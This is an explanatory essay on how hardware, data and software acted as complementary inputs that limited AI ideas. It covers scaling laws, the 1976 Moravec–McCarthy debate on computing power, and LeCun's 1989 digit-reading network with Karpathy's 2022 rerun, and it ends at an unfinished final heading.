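# Hardware, data and software tools as preconditions for AI ideas to pay off

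## What complementary inputs are and how a forecast can use them

When a method in artificial intelligence (AI) fails, either the idea behind it is wrong, or the idea is sound but lacks something it needs, such as a fast enough computer, enough examples to learn from, or software that makes the method practical to try. The two kinds of failure look alike from outside, because in both cases researchers build a system, it performs badly, and they move on to other work. The difference matters to forecasters because a sound idea can pay off later if the missing input arrives, and people can sometimes predict when that will happen.

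Charles Babbage's analytical engine is an old example. Babbage designed this general-purpose mechanical computer in 1837 but never built it, and *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) attributes this partly to his difficulty making parts of the right precision. Engineers rediscovered the stored program and conditional branching about a century later, when they had vacuum tubes to build with.

The best-known case in AI is the neural network. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on these networks, told Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, that in the mid-1980s Hinton's group thought their training method could solve everything. They did not realise that they mainly lacked data and computing power. Hinton has a stake in this account, since he backed the method and it succeeded. A fuller list of his, in lecture slides from the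 University of Waterloo, gives four faults. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small and the computers millions of times too slow, but the other two faults were in the method itself, because the researchers had chosen poor starting values for the network and the wrong mathematical function inside it.

### Neural networks, compute and scaling laws

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, using layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming into it by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the result on. Training sets the weights. During training, the program runs on examples from a training set, compares its outputs with the right answers, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Researchers keep a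 separate test set to check whether the network also works on examples it wasn't trained on.

Backpropagation computes how each weight should change. It starts from the error at the last layer and works backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to get each layer's adjustments from those of the layer after it. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains that each round makes only small changes, and accuracy builds up over thousands, millions or even trillions of examples. Hinton's demonstration in the 1980s used 112 examples, which were facts about who was related to whom in some family trees. He trained the network on 104 of them and tested it on the other eight.

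All of this is arithmetic, and AI researchers call the amount of it compute. They measure it in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for networks that process text, which is that training takes about six FLOP per weight for every token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need almost 19 years for that.

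Kaplan and colleagues also popularized the finding that a language model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, falls along a smooth curve as model size, data or compute grows. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to the curves. In their formula for model size, doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by about 0.95, provided that nothing else is in short supply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the slope can differ between experimental settings, so a scaling law is a local fit to data, not a theorem.

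### Complements and substitutes

The proviso about short supply is where complements come in. Two things are complements when each is worth more in the presence of the other, like left and right shoes. A complementary input, in AI, is something an idea needs before it yields results, and which is itself worth little to that line of work without the idea. The extreme case fits in a toy formula:

result = min(idea, compute, data, tools)

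The result equals the smallest of the four. Suppose that, on a common scale, the idea scores 50, compute 4, data 30 and tools 20. The result is 4. If the idea improves tenfold, to 500, the result is still 4, and an observer who looked only at results would conclude that the improvement was worthless. If compute instead rises tenfold, to 40, the result rises only to 20, because tools are now the smallest number. The input whose shortage currently limits results is the binding input. In this example it changes from compute to tools, and further spending on compute does not raise the result until the tools improve. Hooker makes the same point with what some writers call the Anna Karenina principle, that a deficiency in any one of several factors is enough to make an undertaking fail.

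Substitutes, by contrast, are inputs where more of one makes up for less of another. Two makes of chip that run the same programs at the same speed are substitutes, so a laboratory that cannot get one can buy the other. A better algorithm can also substitute for compute. If it halves the arithmetic needed for a given result, one computer can produce that result as fast as two did before.

Real cases lie between the two, and the scaling laws make it possible to see how. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted the loss of several hundred models with a formula in the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D. With the constants that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports, it reads:

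loss = E + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

E is the loss that remains however much of either input is added. For Chinchilla, the term for size is about 0.083 and the term for data about 0.163, so the model's loss is 0.247 above E. With half the training text, a model would have to be about five times as large to reach the same loss. With a quarter of the text, it would have to be some 2,000 times as large. With a fifth, the data term alone exceeds 0.247, so no model, however large, could reach that loss. Size and data can therefore substitute for each other when the shortfall is small, but they become strict complements when it is large.

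Algorithmic ideas can also be complements to compute or substitutes for it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design that underlies current language models, with the LSTM, an earlier leading design for text. They trained small versions of both and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the Transformer at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. They estimated the factor at about 77 for the compute levels of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with the amount of compute available. Later refinements of the Transformer saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale in the experiments, so a laboratory without them could have matched the result by using a fixed multiple of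 compute. The Transformer was a complement to compute and the refinements were closer to substitutes, a difference that a list of "algorithmic advances" would not show.

Economists express the whole range in one number, the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for the min formula, below one for complements and above one for substitutes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it for compute and human researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how far the firms shifted from staff towards compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments a firm could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically no different from zero.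 The estimates differ because the price of a FLOP dropped while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

I would not lean on either figure.

The evidence is thin, with only 27 yearly observations of four firms, and for lack of better data the calculation assumes that research compute was always one third of training compute. Forecasters can still use the point that the same input can look plentiful or scarce depending on the unit of measurement. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still treated a compute bottleneck on research as a possibility.

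### Two kinds of forecast

An idea-based forecast rests on a judgement of how powerful a method or insight is, such as the belief in Hinton's group that backpropagation would solve everything. Even insiders find such judgements hard. Hinton also told Mitchell that he withdrew as an author of the group's books on neural networks just before publication, because he was convinced that a rival method, the Boltzmann machine, was the better idea and backpropagation a silly one. Small tests can mislead as well. In the 1990s support vector machines, a different way of sorting examples into classes, recognised handwritten digits about as well as neural networks did. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on machine learning data, gives this as one reason why interest in neural networks dwindled. Neural networks were clearly superior on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, but nobody could have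 predicted that from the digit scores.

An input-based forecast depends on when a measurable input will reach a stated level. This approach is appealing partly because technology forecasts tend to get timing wrong. Gwern Branwen's essay *Timing Technology* finds that they are often right about what is possible but much less successful at predicting when it will happen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said in Invention & Technology's *Inventing Is a Lot Like Surfing* that most projects fail because the timing is wrong, even though the inventions work.

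An input-based forecast is testable only if it names the input, the level required, the date by which the input will reach that level, and the result expected when it does. Suppose a forecaster had predicted in 2005 that a collection of a million labelled photographs would exist by 2010, and that a neural network trained on that many would name the main object in four out of five new ones. If the collection did not exist by 2010, the forecaster was wrong about when the data would be available. If it did exist and the network still failed, the forecaster was wrong about how much data was needed, or some other input was lacking. The forecast "Neural networks will work once there is enough data" can't be tested this way, because any failure can be explained by saying there was not yet enough.

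Published forecasts are often incomplete in this way. In his 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that the algorithms and hardware might already exist for machines to write long creative works, complete standard human examinations or even pass the Turing test "in a few years", if people trained them on the right datasets. The essay names the input and the results, but gives no size for the datasets and no date for their arrival. Its suggestion that the hardware was already sufficient also looks doubtful in hindsight, since the compute budgets of notable models have grown about fourfold a year, according to an estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues.

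### Necessary, sufficient and predictable

Arguments about inputs often conflate three claims: that the inputs were necessary for a result, that they were sufficient, and that they were easier to predict than the progress of ideas. In the toy formula, each input is necessary but not sufficient, and the formula doesn't show whether inputs are easier to predict.

Timing alone cannot show that an input was necessary, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Wissner-Gross looked at six celebrated advances, from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari games in 2015, and found that the key algorithm was on average about eighteen years old and the key dataset less than three. That fits the view that data was the limiting input. But all six cases are successes, and the comparison leaves out datasets that led nowhere. The computers were probably also only a few years old, because laboratories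 replace them often. Experiments that hold the idea fixed and vary the input, as the scaling experiments do, give better evidence.

The inputs would be sufficient if the old idea succeeded unchanged once they arrived. Hinton's own account does not show this, because it also includes better units, better ways to keep a network from memorising its examples, and the invention of the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues roughly estimate how much such ideas contributed. Extrapolating from their experiments, they find that an LSTM would have needed about 3,360 times as much compute to match the improved methods by 2023. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million weights, so the estimate could be far off, but it would have to be too high by a very large factor before compute alone looked sufficient in practice.

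Hardware progress has been only partly predictable. Gordon Moore's forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years held for decades, and doubling at that pace gives a factor of a million in forty years. Experts did not necessarily plan on it. In an interview that Galanos and Hinton recorded in June 2024 for a history of AI at Edinburgh, Hinton discussed James Lighthill, whose report in the early 1970s did great damage to British AI, and John McCarthy, a founder of the field who took the other side. Hinton thinks both assumed that computers would never become a million times faster, and calls the assumption plausible for its time. Transistor counts are also an imperfect guide to useful compute. Hooker estimates that microprocessor performance improved about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, and calls the arrival of the chips that made deep neural networks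 practical a fluke. Those chips, graphics processing units (GPUs), perform many simple calculations at once, and their makers had designed them for video games and animation.

A forecaster needs to know how much of each input an AI idea requires, as well as how much will be available. For most of the history of AI, nobody had a way to calculate the requirement. Scaling laws have helped since 2020, within limits. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models and little on more text. Two years later, Hoffmann's group found that most large models of the time had far too little training text for their size, so developers had been making models larger when lack of data was the constraint. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Hoffmann group's corrected formula to small training runs, used it to predict larger ones,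 and found that the errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

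## The 1976 dispute over whether AI lacked computing power or ideas

Before scaling laws, forecasters estimating how much computing AI would need usually started from the human brain. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, did this in one of the field's first forecasts. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that, after five minutes, the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right.

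Turing expressed the hardware requirement mainly as storage. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, but he thought that only a small fraction of it served the higher kinds of thinking, so 10⁹ should be enough. The Manchester computer, on which he ran experiments, held about 165,000. He doubted that machines needed to be any faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells. He described the remaining problem as "mainly one of programming". He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could produce the full 10⁹ in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He suggested that it would be quicker to write a simpler program, modelled on a child's mind, and teach it.

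By 2000, ordinary personal computers had about 125 megabytes of memory, which is the billion binary digits Turing had predicted. But no program of that year could play the imitation game as well as he had predicted, so something other than storage was missing.

The researchers who gave AI its name also thought that programming was the harder part. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) accepted that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain. But it said that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but the researchers' inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. One of the four, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory, about 1/14,000 of what Turing had thought necessary.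 *AI prediction case study 1*, by Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues, points out that expecting AI on such a machine meant assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted. It adds that this was not obviously wrong at the time, because computers could already do mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody yet had reason to think that understanding English would be much harder.

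### Moravec's estimate

Hans Moravec, a student of John McCarthy's at Stanford, came to the opposite view while trying to make a vehicle steer itself using a television camera. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too slow, and that this shortage was distorting research by driving researchers to look for clever shortcuts even where they had no evidence that any existed.

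His main calculation compared human vision with the PDP-10, the standard computer for AI research. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as an image of a million points, or pixels. The eye can process about ten images a second. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that carries out one simple operation, such as detecting edges. Moravec therefore assumed a thousand such operations on every image:

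1,000 operations × 10 images a second = 10,000 million-pixel operations a second

The PDP-10, running carefully hand-written code, took at least 10 seconds to do one of these operations on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. That is a sixteenth of a million pixels, so a full image would take 160 seconds, and the machine's speed was 1/160 of an operation a second. Dividing one speed by the other gives the gap:

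10,000 ÷ (1/160) = 1,600,000

He then cut his estimate by a factor of ten, because a computer can skip operations that a given part of the picture does not need, and rounded it to 100,000 PDP-10s. A second calculation, based on how often 40 billion nerve cells could switch between firing and not firing, gave roughly a million PDP-10s for the whole brain.

Both figures depend heavily on how a computer is organised. Moravec wrote in a revised version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), that the parts of a single PDP-10 might be enough if engineers rewired them for this one task. Programs in interpreted Lisp, a language popular in AI, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines as hand-written code.

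Moravec compared AI to early aviation. Birds had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines, such as Samuel Langley with his steam-powered aircraft, found it extremely difficult. With a strong enough engine, Moravec wrote, even a shingle will fly. Engineers could then learn aerodynamics from crude aeroplanes that worked, which was easier than deriving the best design from first principles. He expected AI to develop in the same way, with researchers using fast computers to test inefficient methods and using the results to find better ones. AI would still need ideas, on this view, but faster computers would help researchers find them sooner.

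Moravec thought the gap could close in ten years. The price of an electronic component had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected a hundredfold drop in the next five, because processors were about to go into washing machines, televisions and cars, and then the usual tenfold drop in the five after that. He estimated that $1,000 already bought a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, if ordered in quantity, so $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million such computers in 1986. This input-based forecast gives a quantity of computing, a price and a date, but it is vague about the result, since Moravec wrote only that human equivalence would be "within reach".

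### McCarthy's slow run

McCarthy replied within three weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, even with a billion times the existing processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

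He then used Moravec's arithmetic to propose a test. If vision takes a thousand operations per image, and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each operation, it should be able to process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The KL-10, a newer model, would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. If speed were the only thing missing, someone should already be able to demonstrate human-level vision on a single picture.

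The logic of McCarthy's test is sound for a program that already exists. Turing had explained that, speed and storage aside, any digital computer can do what any other can, so a program that sees well on a fast machine will give the same answers on a slow one, only later. Moravec had written that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems". McCarthy called this simply false, and his test shows this well, because nobody could say which program to run for the 44 hours.

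The test is much weaker against Moravec's other argument, that researchers needed fast machines to find the program. In the revised essay, Moravec wrote that his vehicle's software took several minutes to process each image, and he often had to process tens of images to tell whether a change had helped, so one trial took hours. Many changes that he thought would improve the software would also have slowed it by another factor of 10 or 100, so testing them would have taken days or weeks.

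Suppose that finding a good vision program takes 1,000 attempts, and that each attempt must process 100 images before anyone can judge it. At 160,000 seconds an image, the work would take a PDP-10 more than 500 years. A machine 100,000 times as fast would finish in under two days. A program that learns would take even longer to judge, because it must first process its training examples. A million images would take the PDP-10 about 5,000 years. Turing's plan for a child machine had the same problem, since he expected the experimenter to teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another.

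McCarthy's doubt about the ideas of 1976 has held up better than his test. Hinton's group did not demonstrate its training method until the following decade. Hinton later listed four faults in that work, and two of them were faults of method. A faster computer in 1976 would not have supplied the corrections for those two. The historical record can't settle whether faster computers would have led people to them sooner.

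McCarthy never gave up the claim that the machines were fast enough. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that in his opinion the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a computer needs a great deal of calculation to match a person, its programmers do not understand the task. It is hard to see what could have changed his mind, because any failure could be blamed on a lack of understanding. He also reported that most AI researchers thought human-level AI needed new fundamental ideas, and concluded that nobody could predict when it would arrive.

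### Why the date slipped

Moravec put dates on his forecasts and repeatedly had to change them. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) reviewed thirty years of these forecasts. The table combines that account with what he published in 1976 and 1998. A PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS (a million instructions a second), so a million PDP-10s come to about 10¹² operations a second.

| When he made the forecast | Operations a second | Machine | Expected date |
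|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1976 | About 10¹² | Processors costing $1 million | About 1986 |
| End of the 1970s | About 10¹² | A supercomputer, with funding like that of the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A home computer costing about $1,000 | Before 2030 |

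Much of the shift in his predicted date comes from changes in what he was predicting. Between 1976 and 1998, his estimate of the required speed rose a hundredfold and his target price fell a thousandfold, so computing had to become 100,000 times cheaper than his original target. At the old rate of a tenfold drop in price every five years, that takes another 25 years, which moves the date from 1986 to 2011. Most of the remaining delay probably comes from the optimistic prices he assumed in 1976.

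Moravec's estimate of the required speed rose because he changed his method. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, does the work of 10⁹ computer operations a second, and scaled this up to the whole brain by the number of nerve cells. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) kept the figure for the retina but scaled it by volume. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴. In a published commentary on the 1998 paper, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of nerve cells instead and got 10¹⁶. Moravec thought that computer performance was by then doubling every year, and at that pace a hundredfold difference would shift the forecast by less than seven years.

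Moravec was less successful at predicting how much computing AI researchers would be able to afford. According to "Power and Presence", a chapter of his book *Robot* (1998), general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank. In the 1960s, American defence money gave AI researchers access to machines costing $10 million. They used $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Each generation was hardly any faster than the last. As the number of researchers grew, the gains from better chips went into giving more of them their own computers.

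In 1978 the largest scientific computers ran at about 100 times the speed of a PDP-10 and sold for around $10 million, while a new PDP-10 had cost about $500,000. The larger machines were better value per operation, but AI laboratories could not afford them. A forecast based on the best computer in the world, or on the price of a transistor, would not have accounted for the laboratories' budgets. In his 1976 essay, Moravec extrapolated the price of computing and assumed that somebody would spend the $1 million.

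Once every researcher had the cheapest useful computer on their desk, budgets per person could fall no further, and available computing power began to rise. Moravec put it at 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998. Over the same years, programs learned to read printed text and recognise continuous speech, and robots drove across the country. Moravec took this as evidence that computing power had been holding AI back. But his examples also involve data. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, had learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers.

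Chess is better evidence because it escaped the freeze. Computer companies wanted the publicity and lent chess programmers their best machines. Programs improved steadily from the 1950s until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's special chips gave it the equivalent of 3 million MIPS for chess, thousands of times what other AI projects had. But chess programmers already had a method that worked, which was to search through possible moves and score the resulting positions. Their success shows that computing power can improve a sound method, but it is much weaker evidence that more power would have helped fields without one.

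The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar objection at the time. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) noted that many AI researchers had avoided the fields where progress had followed computer speed, because they thought speed was the limit there. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Moravec answered that most human skill is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". His forecasts did not track this second input, accumulated knowledge.

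Hanson also asked why, if computing power set the pace, funders should not dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's example, a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20. If funders kept only ten and spent the savings on hardware, those ten would have enough in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in that time. So researchers and computing power were complements even in his model, and he agreed that an extreme increase in one would expose other bottlenecks.

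His experience with unusual hardware supports him on a narrower point, that a computer's rated power may be of little use. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He wrote it half a dozen different ways, but the processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his ordinary workstation.

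### Scoring the hardware forecasts

Moravec's 1976 forecast set the date far too early. By his later figures, a workstation in the mid-1980s cost about $10,000 and provided about 1 MIPS, so a million dollars bought about 100 MIPS. He had predicted nearly a million. The comparison is a little unfair because he had priced only processors and memory, and a workstation is a complete computer, but that can't explain a nearly ten-thousandfold gap. According to Moravec, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million, a record low price for a machine of that speed, and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second. That is roughly $600,000 for each 10¹² operations a second, so his target had been met by then, at most 18 years late.

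The 1998 forecast was much more accurate. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 and can do about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second. That price is close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars, although the rest of the computer costs extra and shops often charged more than the list price. The card reaches its top speed only when doing the same simple operation on many numbers at once, so its operations are not equivalent to the general-purpose instructions that MIPS measures. The comparison is still reasonable for filtering images, the task on which Moravec based his estimate.

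Moravec wrongly expected computers to keep about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, as they had throughout their history. He estimated that the brain holds 100 million megabytes. The card has 32,000, about 3,000 times less, so a forecaster who checked only processor speed would have missed the shortfall and judged the hardware ready.

### The compute for training

Capable general-purpose AI systems appeared in the 2020s, the decade Moravec had named, but developers did not create them on home computers. His figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second is an estimate of the computing power needed to run a finished mind, and it does not include what it takes to produce one.

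At that speed, Moravec's machine would do about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations a year. If each operation counts as one FLOP, Chinchilla's 2022 training run, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, would take the machine about 190 years. If training compute grew fourfold a year for four more years, a run that ranked as highly in 2026 would use about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and take the machine almost 50,000 years.

Moravec anticipated part of this. He expected manufacturers to train robots on large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside each robot, and then copy the results into every unit. Such a factory computer could train Chinchilla in about ten weeks, but would need nearly fifty years for the 2026 run. Moravec did not estimate how much training would be necessary, and the date he gave was for the computer inside each robot.

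Anyone who reasoned from the brain could easily make this omission. Turing had assumed, as a first approximation, that educating a machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ operations a second is about 6 × 10²² operations, a tenth of the number used to train Chinchilla. If machines had learned as efficiently as children, a computer fast enough to run a mind could also have trained one in a reasonable time. Later brain-based forecasts, such as the biological anchors model, estimate training compute separately.

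The distinction between training a model and running it also changes how McCarthy's slow run looks today. A language model needs about two FLOP per weight to produce one token, a third of what it needs per token in training. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, so it needs 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A computer doing a million FLOP a second, about the speed of the machines Moravec and McCarthy were arguing about, would produce one token in 140,000 seconds if it could store the weights. That is slightly less than the 160,000 seconds McCarthy proposed. Training Chinchilla on the same computer would take about 19 billion years, longer than the age of the universe.

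## The digit-reading network of 1989 and what it lacked

Slow training also limited one of the first neural networks to do useful work with images. Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, started on it in early 1988 while working for Hinton in Toronto, using characters he had drawn with a mouse. In October he moved to Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory in New Jersey, and took with him SN, a program he had begun with a student, Léon Bottou, for building and training networks. Less than a year after his first experiments, his new colleagues gave him a big computer and several thousand handwritten digits from US postcodes. LeCun told Mitchell that such a collection seemed huge then, and that his network beat all earlier results on it within two months.

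In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues described the first version of the network, which had 9,760 weights. They trained it on 7,291 images of single digits, each 16 by 16 pixels, and tested it on another 2,007. Training took 23 passes through the images and three days on a Sun workstation. The network misread 5.0 per cent of the test digits.

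The 1989 network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues explained the design for a second version later that year in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. Each detector covers a square of 5 by 5 pixels. The program moves it across the image and records how strongly it responds at each position, producing a map of where a feature, such as an edge, occurs. The next layer averages neighbouring responses, so that a small shift in the digit makes little difference. Later layers repeat both steps on the maps to find combinations of features.

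The first layer of the second version had four detectors with 26 weights each and used each detector at 576 positions. Because all positions shared the same weights, the layer needed only 104 of them; with separate weights at each position, it would have needed 59,904. A network with fewer weights can learn from fewer examples, so LeCun's team used its knowledge of images as a substitute for data. Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan had already built a network with a similar arrangement of layers, the Neocognitron, but he did not have backpropagation to train it.

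### Cheques and photographs

By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's technology to read cheques. At one point it read more than 10 per cent of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI.

LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, described the mature network, LeNet-5. It had 60,000 weights and learned from the 60,000 training digits of the collection now known as MNIST. Training took two to three days, about as long as for the 1989 network, and LeNet-5 misread 0.95 per cent of the test digits. LeNet-1, a small network of the 1989 type with about 2,600 weights, misread 1.7 per cent. According to the 1998 paper, a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training in 1989 and more data than existed then, so the team had not considered one.

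Photographs were much harder. Understanding AI recounts that attempts by LeCun and others to use neural networks on larger and more complex images went badly. Intel's *The Oral History of AI* (2021), which draws on an interview with LeCun, attributes the disappointment partly to a shortage of data. The networks needed a lot of it, and before the web there was no quick way to gather it.

### Why support vector machines took over

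Support vector machines were a strong rival to the networks at reading digits. A support vector machine compares a new image with selected examples from its training set, multiplies each comparison by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts only that one layer of weights, so the machine can't learn features built from other learned features, as a deep network does.

The scores for 1998 were very close. Two teams reported error rates of 1.1 and 1.4 per cent with ordinary support vector machines, and a modified version reached 0.8 per cent. LeNet-5 also reached 0.8 per cent when LeCun's team added distorted copies of the training images, and a combination of three smaller networks reached 0.7 per cent. These figures were uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points. An ordinary support vector machine had no built-in knowledge of images, so it would have done just as well if somebody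 had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. It needed a lot of computation, about 14 million multiplications and additions per digit, but a slimmed-down version needed only about 60 per cent more than LeNet-5.

Hinton later gave other reasons for the switch, saying that support vector machines took less expertise to use, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory behind them. LeCun agrees about the theory but thinks researchers were wrong to choose on that basis, since the networks worked. Both men have a stake in the question.

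In 1995 Larry Jackel, who ran LeCun's group, bet that by 2000 people would understand theoretically why big neural networks worked well on large datasets. His colleague Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet that they would not, and also that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both men knew neural networks and support vector machines very well, but they based their forecasts on the ideas. By Hinton's account both were wrong, because the real obstacle was the size of computers and datasets.

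Company politics also contributed to the decline, independently of any limits on computing power or data. When AT&T split up in 1996, the researchers ended up in a different company from the cheque-reader business and the patents on convolutional networks, which did not expire until 2007. LeCun told Mitchell that the project dissolved and that he turned to compressing scanned documents. He returned to neural networks in 2002.

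Most of the field had lost interest in neural networks by the time the 1998 paper appeared. The paper correctly predicted that their advantage would become "more striking as training databases continue to increase in size", but it gave no database size or date.

### Karpathy's rerun

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, rebuilt the 1989 network in modern software to see what had limited it. His copy made 82 errors on 2,007 test digits, compared with about 100 for the original. He then tried modern methods, a training set seven times as large, and both together.

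| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 errors | 54 errors |
| Modern methods | 32 errors | 24 errors |

He added the modern methods in steps. A different formula for the training error let the network fit its training digits perfectly, but test errors rose to 87. A newer procedure for adjusting the weights reduced them to 72. He then shifted the training images at random by up to one pixel, and errors fell to 43. Finally, he added dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend too much on any of them. He also used a simpler function inside each unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), and together these changes reduced errors to 32.

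The biggest drop in errors came from shifting the images, which makes new training examples out of old ones. Dropout also reduces memorisation of a small training set. These effects probably explain why the extra data removed 28 errors under the old methods and only 8 under the new ones. In this experiment ideas and data were partial substitutes, although the counts are small enough that chance could explain some of the pattern.

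Both improvements also used more compute. The modern methods required almost four times as much training, which would have extended the original three days to nearly twelve. In the run with more data, Karpathy made 100 passes over 50,000 images, so the network saw 30 times as many examples as in the original 23 passes over 7,291. That would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation. Fewer passes might have been enough, since LeNet-5 settled after ten or twelve, but his experiment increased both data and compute.

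Karpathy could do this because his laptop finished the basic run in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast as the workstation. Speed helps in finding ideas as well as using them, as Moravec had argued. One workstation could do about 120 three-day runs in a year, and the laptop could do as many in three hours. Karpathy also knew which methods to try because other people had been running experiments for 33 years.

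Some later inventions were no use to Karpathy. Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, and batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, matter only in much larger networks. ReLU made no substantial difference by itself, so anyone who had tried it on the 1989 network would probably have dropped it. Yet LeCun told Mitchell that ReLU and proper normalisation were among the tricks that later allowed people to train very deep networks directly. After using up the methods that helped, Karpathy concluded that further large gains would need a bigger network, and that in 1989 the computer would have become the limit.

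The main weakness of the rerun is its data. Karpathy believed that the original digits were lost, so he simulated them by shrinking randomly chosen MNIST images, using 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing, as in 1989. A straightened version of what appear to be the original digits does survive, with the same split. Its distributors call an error rate of 2.5 per cent excellent. That is about 50 errors, compared with Karpathy's 32, so the real digits were probably harder.

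Le Cun and colleagues traced about half of their second network's errors to the earlier step that cut postcodes into separate digits, and another quarter to wrong labels. No learning method could do much about these faults, so modern methods would probably have removed a smaller share of the errors in 1989 than they did in the simulation.

### How much of the delay came from missing ideas

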